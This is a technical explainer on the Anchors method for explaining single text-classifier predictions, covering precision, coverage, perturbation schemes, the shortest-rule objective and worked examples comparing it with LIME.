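# Anchor explanations for text classifiers: finding the shortest rule that meets a precision threshold

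## Explaining one text classification with a rule

An anchor explains one prediction by a text classifier. It is a small set of words from the text. As long as these words stay, changing the rest of the text will almost never change the prediction. For example, when a model classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". The method for finding these words, called Anchors, belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to give people usable reasons for a model's outputs.

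A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one class from a fixed list. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, and moderation classifiers sort posts into acceptable and abusive. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output agrees with most of the labels. A modern language model has hundreds of millions or even billions of these numbers, and no one can tell from them why the model classified a particular review as negative.

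A good score on fresh test data does not fill that gap. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes two classifiers that had to tell documents about Christianity from those about atheism. The one with higher accuracy on held-out data was much worse, which was easy to see from the words behind a single prediction. The paper also mentions a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class, so a model could score well just by using the number. An explanation that lists the patient ID reveals this fault, which test scores hide.

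Anchors treats the classifier as a black box. The method repeatedly submits texts and records the class returned for each, without using the model's internal structure. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, describe such a model as "accessible only through value queries". The same procedure therefore works for decision trees, neural networks and future types of model. However, the explanation depends entirely on the model's outputs for a particular collection of texts, and a different collection can lead to a different explanation.

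The explanation is also local, meaning that it concerns one prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a global explanation as one that describes a model's general reasoning over a wide region of inputs, independent of any specific input. A faithful global description of a large model would be far too long to read, but the model's behaviour around one sentence may be simple enough to state in a line. Features that matter near one text may not matter near another, so the reader of a local explanation also needs to know which other texts it applies to.

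### From weighted words to a rule

Anchors grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), on this point. LIME comes from the 2016 paper with the Christianity and atheism example, and Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, call it one of the two most widely adopted techniques for explaining a trained model. For a text, LIME makes many copies, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, in which each word contributes a fixed amount when present and nothing when absent. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The reader sees a short list of words with their weights, coloured by the class each word favours.

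Suppose a sentiment model handles "not" roughly as a person would. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not bad" leaves "This movie is bad", and the prediction turns negative, so "not" gets a positive weight. Now take "This movie is not very good", the companion sentence in the lecture slides for *Explanations for ML Models* (Li and Lee, 2023). Deleting "not" leaves "This movie is very good", and the prediction turns positive, so "not" gets a negative weight. Each list of weights is correct for its own sentence, but a reader who has seen only the first may well conclude that the model treats "not" as a sign of a positive review.

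Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, found this problem with LIME explanations for a neural network they had trained to predict the sentiment of reviews. They call it unclear coverage, because the list doesn't show which other sentences it applies to. In principle a LIME explanation holds for texts "close" to the original, but closeness here is a mathematical distance that people do not compute in their heads. Readers also have to add up the weights in the list to get a prediction, which becomes laborious with more than a few words.

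An anchor replaces the list with a conditional: if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts positive. "This movie is not very good" does not contain "bad", so the rule does not apply, and the reader should not use it to draw a conclusion about that sentence. That sentence has its own anchor, {not, good}, for a negative prediction. Both rules can contain "not" without conflict because neither gives the word a value by itself. The rules use ordinary words, even though the network's inputs were sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

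Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, applied the idea beyond sentiment, to a system that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, the system answered "What is the mustache made of?" with "banana". The anchor was the single word "What". For the same picture, about 95% of questions containing "What" got the answer "banana", including one about what the ground was made of. A high LIME weight on "What" would have hinted at the fault, but the rule gives the reader something definite to test.

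Still, the high probability for {not, bad} applies to altered versions of the original sentence, not to every English sentence with those two words. Taken literally, the rule predicts a positive label for "The acting is not convincing and the script is bad," which any decent sentiment model should label negative. An anchor makes it clear when its condition holds, which a weighted list does not, but the rule alone doesn't show how reliable it is on texts unlike the original.

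A rule also leaves out information that weights provide. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice between the two methods as "a local linear model versus a local rule" and point out that an anchor assigns no number to any feature. A reader cannot tell from {not, bad} which word mattered more, or whether "movie" counted slightly against the prediction.

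### Anchor, length, precision and coverage

Four terms recur throughout the literature on the method, and all of them have a plain meaning.

An *anchor* is a non-empty set of word positions in the text being explained. In "This movie is not bad", the anchor {not, bad} is the set of positions four and five. A five-word sentence has 31 possible anchors. Anchors are defined by position because a word can appear more than once. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) uses the test sentence "Food is very very very very good!", where an anchor may keep one "very" in place and leave the other three open to change.

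The *length* of an anchor is the number of positions in it. The anchor {not, bad} has length 2, and an anchor made of "good" and two of the four "very"s has length 3. Length is a rough measure of how much effort a rule takes to read.

*Precision* is the probability that the model keeps its prediction when the anchor's words stay and a random process changes some of the others. Koszut's lecture slides, *Anchors*, list "This audio is not bad" and "This novel is not bad" among the altered texts for the running example. If the model classifies 97% of such texts as positive in the long run, the precision of {not, bad} is 0.97. If the anchor is "bad" alone, the random process can also remove "not". Suppose it does so in half of the altered texts, and the model classifies those texts as negative. The precision of {bad} is then only about 0.5, so the anchor needs both words.

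*Coverage* is how often the rule applies, but sources measure it differently. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) defined it as the share of altered texts that contain the anchor when no words are held fixed. If a coin flip decides whether each word stays, "not" and "bad" both remain in a quarter of the altered texts, so the coverage of {not, bad} is 0.25. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) counts real documents instead. In its example, a restaurant review praises the menu and the food, then adds "The service is not bad, prices are fine." The anchor for the positive prediction is {great, not, bad, fine}, with precision 0.97. Its coverage is 0.12 because 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. Coverage over a collection depends on how common the words are in real writing, so the two measures can differ for the same anchor.

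Adding a word to an anchor makes the rule more specific, so coverage falls or stays the same, while precision usually rises. An anchor containing the entire text has a precision of exactly 1 because nothing is left to change, but it is useless because it shows only that the model gives the same answer to the same text. The method therefore looks for a short anchor whose precision meets a threshold, 0.95 by default.

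### Enough for the prediction, but not always needed

An anchor states a sufficient condition for the prediction, but people who receive an explanation often want to know what they would have to change to get a different result. A typical case is someone whose post a moderation system has blocked.

Bassan and colleagues call the two kinds of answer *sufficient reasons* and *contrastive reasons*. A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever happens to the rest, and a contrastive reason is a set of features that can alter the prediction when changed. Anchors are a relaxed form of sufficient reason. The prediction has to hold with high probability instead of always, which keeps explanations short. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan approval where a strict guarantee might require six facts about the applicant, while income and debt ratio alone might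 settle the decision for 98% of the applicants who match on those two.

A small experiment by Lopardo and Garreau shows that an anchor can be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it. They built a classifier that returns "positive" if a text contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". They then ran Anchors on a review with all three words in it, and the anchor was {good}. This is correct, since "good" alone guarantees the positive class. But deleting "good" does not change the prediction, because the review still contains "not" and "bad". Flipping the prediction requires removing "good" and at least one of the other two words, which the anchor does not show.

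In the strict case, a set of features is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026). In the experiment, {good} is not contrastive because the words outside it include "not" and "bad", which together produce a positive prediction. {good, not} is contrastive because "bad" without "not" does not produce one. A reader could in principle work out what would change a prediction from a complete list of sufficient sets, but not from the single set that Anchors returns.

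The distinction between sufficiency and necessity also applies to single words. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, discuss the sentence "I hate women" and a perfect hate-speech classifier. The word "women" should have low sufficiency, since mentioning women is not hateful. It should have fairly high necessity, since hate speech requires a target group and "I hate oranges" does not qualify. A single importance score for "women" would not separate these two facts. An anchor is clearer because it is always a claim about sufficiency. But the claim applies to the whole set of words, so a reader who sees "women" in an anchor should not infer that the word alone triggers the classifier.

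### Origin of the method

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had also developed LIME, introduced the method in a 2016 workshop paper as aLIME, for "anchor LIME". They already posed the task as a search for the shortest rule with high precision. In the full version, presented in 2018 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), they dropped the old name, gave a more elaborate search procedure and added a study with human users. Software toolkits such as Alibi adopted the method, but nobody had worked out mathematically what it returns on texts, even for classifiers simple enough to understand without an explanation, until Lopardo and colleagues did so in 2023. They based their analysis on the publicly released code, which by default alters texts differently from how the 2018 paper describes. More recently, *Learning Global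 Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) singles out decision rules of this type for their conceptual clarity, while Koriche and colleagues object that Anchors offers no formal guarantee on how short the returned rule will be.

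## How altered texts define a rule's precision

The precision of an anchor depends on the classifier f, on the text x that it explains, and on a random process that produces altered versions of x. This process is the perturbation distribution, D. "D given A" is the same process with the words of the anchor A left untouched. The precision of A is then

Prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), where z is a text drawn from D given A.

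A rule's precision is the average score of altered texts over D given A, where a text scores 1 if the model assigns it the same class as x and 0 if not. *MAnchors* (2025) writes the definition in this form. The score depends only on the class, so with two classes, an altered text still scores 1 when the model's confidence falls from 99% to 51%. The score also uses the model's own prediction for x, not the true class, so an anchor can have perfect precision even when the model mistakes a furious review for a positive one.

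A small case can be done by hand. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" exactly when a text contains both "not" and "bad", and D replaces each word outside the anchor, with probability 1/2, by the meaningless token UNK. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor {not, bad} leaves three free words, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely altered texts, from the full sentence down to "UNK UNK UNK not bad". All eight are positive and the precision is 1. The anchor {bad} leaves four free words and 16 altered texts. Half of them have lost "not", so the precision is 0.5. (Longer texts have far too many versions to list, and the software estimates precision from a sample.)

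If D instead replaces only nouns, every altered text keeps "not", and the precision of {bad} rises from 0.5 to 1 even though the classifier, sentence and anchor are unchanged. A precision figure is therefore meaningful only when D is specified.

### UNK replacement as a coin flip

In the code that Ribeiro released with the method, D is UNK replacement by default. Lopardo and colleagues set out how the code draws from D given A:

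1. Make n identical copies of the text.
2. For each free word, draw a number B from the binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/2, which is the distribution of the number of heads in n fair coin flips. B is the number of copies that will lose this word.
3. Pick B of the n copies at random, with every set of B copies equally likely, and write UNK over the word in those copies.

With ten copies of "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code might draw B = 4 for "fox" and then pick copies 2, 5, 6 and 9. For "jumps", it draws a new B and picks copies again.

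Lopardo and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the procedure is equivalent to flipping a separate fair coin for each free word in each copy, so the copies are independent even though the code fixes how many of them lose each word. To see why, consider one free word and one particular set of m copies. The probability that B equals m is C(n, m)/2ⁿ, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m copies out of n. Given B = m, the code picks this particular set with probability 1/C(n, m). The product is 1/2ⁿ, whatever the size of the set. Flipping one fair coin per copy also gives every set probability 1/2ⁿ, so the two procedures have the same distribution. The code draws separately for each word, so the flips are also independent across words.

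Strictly, sampling from D given A means running D on the whole text and keeping only the results in which every anchor word remains. When D chooses independently whether to replace each word, the code can sample from the same distribution by keeping the anchor words fixed and making random choices only for the others.

The coin flips also determine how much the altered texts differ from the original. The Yelp reviews in a sample used by Lopardo and colleagues averaged 133 words. With a three-word anchor, a review of that length has 130 free words, and about 95% of its altered versions lose between 54 and 76 of them. Versions missing only a few words almost never occur, so the "local" neighbourhood of a long review consists of texts missing about half their words.

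LIME's sampling is similar but treats repeated words differently. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME picks a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words, chooses that many distinct words, and deletes every occurrence of each. Anchors instead gives each occurrence outside the anchor its own 1/2 chance of being replaced. "Food is very very very very good!" has four distinct words, and LIME deletes every "very" in 5/8 of its copies. If no "very" is in the anchor, UNK replacement removes all four in only 1/16 of its copies.

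### Replacing words with other words

The 2018 paper describes a different D. Ribeiro and colleagues replace a word with a random word of the same part of speech, favouring words close to the original in an embedding space, where words with similar uses lie near each other. They describe the resulting sentences as coherent. According to Lopardo and colleagues, however, the official release does not implement this scheme. Its alternative to UNK is a masked language model, a neural network trained to fill in blanks. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reports that the code blanks out words and that DistilBERT, a small language model, fills the blanks one after another, each time drawing from its 500 most probable words.

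Seldon's Alibi toolkit offers all three ways of altering text, which its module *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text* calls "unknown", "similarity" and "language_model". The default is "unknown", with a replacement probability of 0.5. The code for this option uses the same binomial draw and random choice of copies as the original release.

Alibi's "similarity" option also differs from the paper's scheme. By default, it chooses with equal probability among the nearest words with the right part of speech, instead of favouring the closest. It alters only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and determiners. Conjunctions and particles stay as they are, and the grammar software that Alibi uses normally labels "not" as a particle. In "This movie is not bad", "not" would then stay in every altered text, much as in the nouns-only example above, and {bad} alone could be the anchor for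 a positive prediction. Any word that D cannot change is in effect part of every anchor, even though the anchor does not list it.

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* shows how much the choice matters. Its classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, and it gives a negative label to the sentence "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The required precision is 0.95 throughout.

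| How free words change | Anchor | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| UNK | {flashy} | 0.99 |
| Similar words, up to 100 candidates, all equally likely | {exercise, vapid} | 0.99 |
| Similar words, up to 20 candidates, closer ones favoured | {exercise, flashy} | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT, all blanks filled at once | {exercise, flashy, opaque} | 0.95 |
| DistilBERT, blanks filled one at a time | {flashy, exercise, vapid} | 0.96 |

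The example has one run per setting, and the search is partly random, so some of the variation may be chance. But it makes sense that the UNK anchor is the shortest, because UNK replacement can only remove evidence. Once "flashy" is fixed, the most it can do is remove the other negative words. Real replacement words can also add evidence for the other class. For example, one of the DistilBERT texts that the model labelled positive called the film a "deeply enjoyable exercise in imagination and mystification". When D includes such texts, an anchor needs more words to meet the precision threshold.

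Neither alternative reliably produces normal English. The similarity option produced "narratively blue and economically vapid exercise since style and intuition". When DistilBERT fills all the blanks at once, it predicts each one independently, which leads to phrases like "highly an exercise". Filling them one at a time produces text that reads better but takes much more computation.

Filling blanks with a language model can also raise the precision of an anchor that the classifier ignores, because the model picks words that fit the context, and the anchor is part of that context. For example, a classifier might react to "terrible" and ignore "refund". If "refund" stays in the text, the language model may well fill the blanks around it with complaints, and the classifier then predicts "negative" more often. The precision of {refund} goes up because of how people write about refunds, and a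 reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the word. With UNK replacement, keeping a word that the classifier ignores cannot raise the precision.

### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to UNK replacement is that no one writes texts like "UNK movie UNK not bad", so the model has never had to classify one. Such inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they are unlike the data the model was trained on. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) describes the usual worry, which is that a prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing words' information is lost.

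Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version is too weak, because for a particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. They argue instead from what readers expect. People take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers with which training began. Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If the word is replaced with a mask token, the symbol that marks a blank, the output is the same for every word. No training example shaped that output, yet every explanation of the model would rest on it. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because the explanations convey something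 other than what people take them to convey.

They also measured the effect by training ten copies each of two language models on two classification tasks, varying only the random seed, and then removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random by five methods. They used accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the model. Mask tokens, the closest of the five to UNK, were among the two best methods. Averaging the prediction over a language model's suggestions often scored more than ten points below the best method, which is surprising if natural-looking text is supposed to solve the problem. The proxy may partly explain this result, because a language model can insert words that change the right answer, and a classifier that responds correctly to those words is then counted as wrong.

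Their remedy is to show the model blanked texts during training, with the original labels. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on blanked texts. It also affected the search for small sets of words that preserve a prediction. On SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, a random search in ordinary models found words that, kept alone, left the model slightly more confident than the full text did. In the retrained models, the same kind of search lost about 15 points of confidence. The gap was small on the other data sets. The SNLI result is still a problem for anchors, because it suggests that a few words can look sufficient partly because the blanked text pushes the model to an extreme. Retraining also doesn't help someone who can only submit texts to a finished model, the situation Anchors was made for.

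How serious the problem is depends on the classifier. A model that works from word counts ignores any token outside its vocabulary, so it treats a text with UNKs as a shorter text. For language models the evidence is mixed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, on sentences from film reviews. They replaced 10% to 50% of the words with an unknown-word token, starting with the most important words. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. By this measure, only 0.6% to 1.8% of the altered texts were out-of-distribution for a version trained specifically on this task, compared with 97% to 99.8% for the general-purpose version that follows instructions.

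The low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because each version of the model was evaluated using its own probability estimates. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that training on a single task makes those estimates worse, so the specialised model may have become less able to detect odd text. The high figure matters more now that many people classify texts by prompting a general-purpose model. For those classifiers, a precision based on UNK texts describes behaviour on inputs to which the model itself assigns very low probability.

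The choice of replacement may matter less than this suggests. *SyntaxShap* (2024) removed words in two ways, by switching off the model's attention to them and by swapping in random vocabulary items, and both produced the same ranking of explanation methods. But a ranking can stay the same when all the scores shift together, while the same shift could move a rule's precision across a fixed threshold. Blanking also remains common, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses mask tokens to test explanations.

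The most direct check on anchors themselves is a small experiment by Lopardo and colleagues. Their theory predicts which words an anchor will contain under UNK replacement, and they tested whether the prediction also holds when BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, supplies the replacements. They ran Anchors on 50 restaurant reviews with a three-layer neural network. They measured the similarity between each anchor and the predicted words as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.83 ± 0.2, at least as good as the 0.68 ± 0.2 for the same type of network on restaurant reviews with UNK. The BERT runs took ten times as long and produced longer anchors.

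The method seems to find much the same words either way, at least in this case, but I would not treat the objection as answered.

The network used word counts, so UNK tokens did not confuse it. The reviews in that collection average 11 words, and the list of predicted words is always as long as the anchor, so longer anchors overlap with it more by chance alone. The longer anchors show that the precision figures did not carry over, because rules long enough to meet the threshold under UNK replacement often missed it when BERT chose the words.

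### What a precision of 95% covers

A reported precision of 0.95 for the rule {not, bad} means that the classifier keeps its original prediction on about 95% of the altered versions of one sentence that contain both words, when those versions are drawn from one distribution D. It doesn't measure how often the classifier makes that prediction on real reviews containing both words.

The two shares can differ because every version of D described here only changes words in place. Real reviews can also have extra clauses, a different word order or a "not" that is further from "bad", and an anchor's precision doesn't measure how the model would respond to those differences.

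The average also doesn't show which texts a rule fails on. With seven free words, UNK replacement produces 128 equally likely texts, and a rule can fail on six of them and still pass the 0.95 threshold. Only a few of the 128 will read as English, and the six failures could include all of those except the original. The reported precision would be the same if all six were gibberish. Reading the failures therefore helps, and Alibi returns examples of them along with the anchor. If the model changed its answer on "deeply enjoyable exercise in imagination", it was probably right to do so, but a change on a string of UNKs is weak evidence of how it treats real reviews.

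A more direct check is to collect real documents that contain the anchor's words, run the classifier on them and count how often it gives the predicted class. This also measures precision, but over real documents instead of D. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues already do something similar by fixing the anchor's columns and filling in the others from rows of a real data set. With text, the check works only when the anchor's words appear together in many documents, and longer anchors appear in fewer documents.

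## The objective: the shortest rule above a precision threshold

A single text can have many anchors with high precision, and some of them are useless. Anchors chooses among them by length. It looks for the shortest anchor that is precise enough:

minimise |A| subject to Prec(A) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here |A| is the length of the anchor, and ε is the tolerance, the largest share of altered texts on which the rule may fail. The default ε of 0.05 gives the usual threshold of 0.95. Some papers write the threshold as τ = 1 − ε.

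### Why precision is the condition and length the goal

Fixing a precision threshold and searching for the shortest anchor gives every rule the same minimum reliability. If the method searched for the most precise anchor instead, it could always return the whole text, which has a precision of 1 but explains nothing. Limiting anchors to three words would give sensible answers, but one rule might hold for 99% of altered texts and the next for only 60%, so the reader would have to check the precision every time. Ribeiro and colleagues treat reliability as essential in their 2018 paper, because people who confidently predict what a model will do but are often wrong have not understood it.

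When the precision threshold is fixed, difficult predictions get long rules. In one example from "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations", a model gives a person a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. The anchor needs nine of the twelve facts recorded about that person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin admit that readers learn little from such a rule except that the prediction is a close call, and that LIME's weights may be more useful there.

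The problem has a solution whenever the classifier always gives the same text the same class. A rule that includes the whole text then meets any threshold, and since a text has finitely many possible rules, at least one of those that qualify is the shortest. A language model whose answers are partly random may give the same text different classes, so even the whole text could miss the threshold. A limit on rule length can also leave no valid rule. Seldon's Alibi library lets users set such a limit, and if no rule within it qualifies, the library returns the most precise candidate it found, along with a warning.

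The empty rule, at the other extreme, holds no words fixed. The definition of an anchor excludes it, but Alibi tests it first and can return it if the model keeps its prediction on more than 95% of altered texts with nothing held fixed. An empty result means that the prediction hardly depends on which words D removes, not that the software made an error.

### A worked example with three words

Suppose a review consists of the words "great", "tasty" and "slow". The classifier gives +1 for "great", +1 for "tasty" and −1 for "slow", and predicts "positive" if the sum is above 0. The full review scores 1, so the prediction is "positive". D replaces words with UNK, which scores 0.

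To find the precision of {great}, we keep "great" and let "tasty" and "slow" each stay or be removed, which gives four equally likely texts. The score is 1 if both words are removed, 2 if only "tasty" remains, 0 if only "slow" remains, and 1 if both remain. Three of the four texts are classified as positive, so the precision is 0.75. We calculate the precision of the other anchors the same way.

| Anchor | Length | Precision | Qualifies at ε = 0.05 | Qualifies at ε = 0.25 |
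|---|---|---|---|---|
| {great} | 1 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| {tasty} | 1 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| {slow} | 1 | 0.25 | no | no |
| {great, slow} | 2 | 0.5 | no | no |
| {tasty, slow} | 2 | 0.5 | no | no |
| {great, tasty} | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| {great, tasty, slow} | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |

At ε = 0.05, two anchors qualify, and {great, tasty} is the shorter. At ε = 0.25, the required precision is 0.75, and {great} and {tasty} both meet it exactly. They are also the same length, so the objective has two equally good solutions, and a reader who sees only {great} cannot tell that {tasty} is the other.

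The table also shows that adding a word can lower precision. {great} has a precision of 0.75, but {great, slow} has only 0.5, because "slow" counts against the prediction and now stays in every altered text. At ε = 0.25, {great} and the full text qualify but {great, slow} does not, so a search can't assume that adding words to a valid rule keeps it valid.

There is a limit to how much damage one word can do. Under UNK replacement, a free word w stays in half of the altered texts, so

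Prec(A) = ½ Prec(A with w added) + ½ P(same class, given that A stays and w is replaced).

Adding w therefore raises the precision exactly when the model keeps its prediction more often with w than without it. The same equation holds for failure rates, which cannot be negative, so adding one word can at most double the failure rate. Adding "slow" to {great} does double it, from 0.25 to 0.5. A rule with a precision of 0.97 could fall to 0.94 after one more word, just below the default threshold.

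### Three published versions

In their 2016 workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the shortest rule whose precision is above a threshold. They wanted to balance how reliable a rule is, how often it applies and how much effort it takes to use. The precision threshold sets the required reliability. Minimizing length addresses the other two, since they use length as a stand-in for effort and note that longer anchors apply less often.

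The 2018 paper puts coverage in place of length:

maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An anchor's precision is a fixed number, but the algorithm can only estimate it from a sample of altered texts. The condition is therefore stated as a probability, and δ limits the risk that sampling error lets an imprecise rule through. The 2016 paper also proposed accepting rules on the basis of samples but left this out of the formula, so the real change is in what the method optimises. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two searches in 2018. The simpler one adds one word at a time and aims for a short anchor, while the one they used in their experiments compares several candidates and returns the valid anchor with the largest coverage.

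Lopardo and colleagues (2023) return to minimising length, with exact precision and no δ, because coverage over a collection of documents can be slow to compute and often no collection is available when someone wants an explanation. They also report that the default code minimises length. Seldon's documentation for Alibi describes the goal as maximum coverage, but by default the software adds one word at a time and stops at the first valid rule, so it finds short rules, though not always the shortest.

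The 2018 version remains in use, and *MAnchors* still defines the method's output as the rule with maximum coverage. In research on the computational complexity of explanations, however, the standard objective is now to minimize length. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features that preserves a prediction with a required probability when the values of the remaining features are drawn uniformly at random. If each feature records whether a word is present or replaced, this is the same as flipping a fair coin for each free word, and the smallest set is the shortest anchor. In one of the paper's examples, a set needs 251 features to guarantee the prediction. The paper also shows that allowing one failure in a million can shrink the smallest set by an arbitrarily large factor, even for linear models.

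Requiring the shortest rule is stricter than requiring a rule without unnecessary words. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) calls a shortest set *minimum* and a set without unnecessary words *minimal*. The earlier classifier returns "positive" if a text contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review that contains each of these words once, {not, bad} has a precision of 1, and dropping either word lowers it to 0.75, so {not, bad} is minimal at the default threshold. But {good} also has a precision of 1 and is shorter, so only {good} is a minimum set. Anchors aims for the minimum, which is hard to find even for decision trees.

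### When the shortest rule is also the most general

The 2016 and 2018 versions look like different problems, but under UNK replacement they have the same solutions. Each word stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the probability that all the anchor's positions stay, which is its coverage over D, is 1/2 multiplied by itself |A| times:

cov(A) = (1/2)^|A| = 2^(−|A|).

An anchor's coverage depends only on its length. It is 0.5 for one word, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three, halving with each extra word. So among the anchors that meet the precision condition, those with the largest coverage are exactly the shortest ones.

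The formula also means that coverage over D depends only on the number of words in the anchor. Any two-word anchor has a coverage of 0.25, regardless of the text, the classifier or how common the words are. The anchor {great, not, bad, fine} in the earlier restaurant review has a coverage of 2^(−4), or about 0.06, over D, but 0.12 over the collection of reviews.

The derivation applies to word positions, but a reader sees an anchor as a set of words. In "Food is very very very very good!", an anchor on one particular "very" has a coverage of 1/2. But at least one "very" remains in 15 out of 16 altered texts, so the rule "if 'very' is present" applies much more often than the formula gives.

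Maximizing coverage also may not give the shortest rule if D changes some words more often than others. For example, Alibi's similarity option normally leaves "not" unchanged. If D changes "bad" half the time, {bad} and {not, bad} both have a coverage of 0.5, so adding "not" makes the rule longer without making it less general.

The difference is larger for coverage over real documents. In an invented collection of 1,000 restaurant reviews, "scrumptious" appears in 3, "great" in 280, "friendly" in 120, and both "great" and "friendly" in 60. Suppose that a review contains all three words, and that {scrumptious} and {great, friendly} both have a precision of 0.96, while neither "great" nor "friendly" meets the threshold alone. The shortest rule is {scrumptious}, which covers 0.3% of the collection. The two-word rule covers 6%, twenty times as many reviews, so it would be more useful for predicting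 what the classifier will do with the next hundred reviews.

Adding words to a rule never increases its coverage, so a shorter anchor can have lower real coverage than a longer one only if the longer one doesn't contain all the shorter one's words.

The 2018 paper's reason for optimising coverage is clearest for tables of data, such as loan records. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues draw altered records from a real data set, so coverage over D is the share of real records that match the rule. Two rules with the same number of conditions can have very different coverage. With UNK replacement, coverage over D does not depend on how common words are in real writing, so switching the goal from coverage to length changes nothing.

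*ReasonX* (2026) compares Anchors on tabular data with a tool that takes its rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the model. Over 100 test cases, raising the required precision made the anchors longer and lowered their coverage, as expected. But the other tool's rules were longer on average and still had higher coverage. A condition on a number can be narrow or wide, so a rule with several wide conditions can cover more cases than a rule with one narrow condition. Similarly, a rule that requires several common words can cover more texts than a rule that requires one rare word.

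### Length as a measure of effort

Short rules are also easier to use. Someone who applies an anchor to a new text has to check whether the text contains each of the anchor's words, so every extra word adds work. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) summarises relevant experiments. In one, people tended to spend more time on more complex tasks, and in another, the size of the rules affected how fast, how accurately and how confidently people answered. The paper mainly covers lists of many rules, so it supports the general idea but doesn't show how much harder an anchor is to use when it has a third or fourth word.

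The number of words in a rule is a rough measure of how hard the rule is to understand. People read "not bad" as one phrase, but two words that are forty words apart in a long review take more effort to connect.

People also don't necessarily find short rules more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people compared pairs of rules, for example about the properties of mushrooms, and chose the more plausible one. They preferred the longer rule on two of the data sets, and the results gave no sign of a preference for shorter ones. Those rules described patterns in data, not the behaviour of a model, so the result may not apply to anchors. But it suggests that a reader may distrust a one-word anchor such as {flashy} because it seems too thin to justify a verdict on a film, even if it describes the classifier correctly. An anchor should report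 what is enough for the model, which is sometimes a single word.

### Choosing among equally short rules

The objective doesn't say what to do when several valid anchors have the same minimum length. Lopardo and colleagues complete it with a procedure that examines every possible anchor and applies three filters:

1. Keep the anchors with a precision of at least 1 − ε.
2. Of these, keep the shortest.
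3. Of these, keep the most precise. If several remain, pick one at random, with equal probability.

In the three-word example at ε = 0.05, the second filter leaves only {great, tasty}. At ε = 0.25, it leaves {great} and {tasty}, which tie on the third filter, so one is chosen at random. If "great" counted +2 instead of +1, the precision of {great} would rise to 1, because "slow" could no longer bring the sum down to 0, while {tasty} would stay at 0.75. Both would still pass the first two filters at ε = 0.25, and the third would select {great}.

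This procedure is called *exhaustive Anchors* when it uses exact precision. *Empirical Anchors* applies the same filters but estimates precision from samples. Both are tools for studying the method, since checking every anchor takes too long for everyday use.

The default code omits the third filter. It compares candidates by estimated precision during the search, but accepts one that is slightly worse than the best. In Alibi this tolerance, η, is 0.15 by default, so a rule with a precision of 0.96 can be returned instead of an equally short one with 0.99. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, point out that the official code is not designed to return the best anchor. When the classifier is very confident, many short anchors may qualify, and chance largely determines which one the reader sees.

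Alibi can also keep several candidates of each length and then pick the valid one with the largest estimated coverage. Under UNK replacement, this choice is nearly random because all anchors of the same length have exactly the same coverage, and their estimates differ only through sampling noise. For two-word anchors, the estimate comes from 10,000 altered texts and typically differs from the true value of 0.25 by about 0.004.

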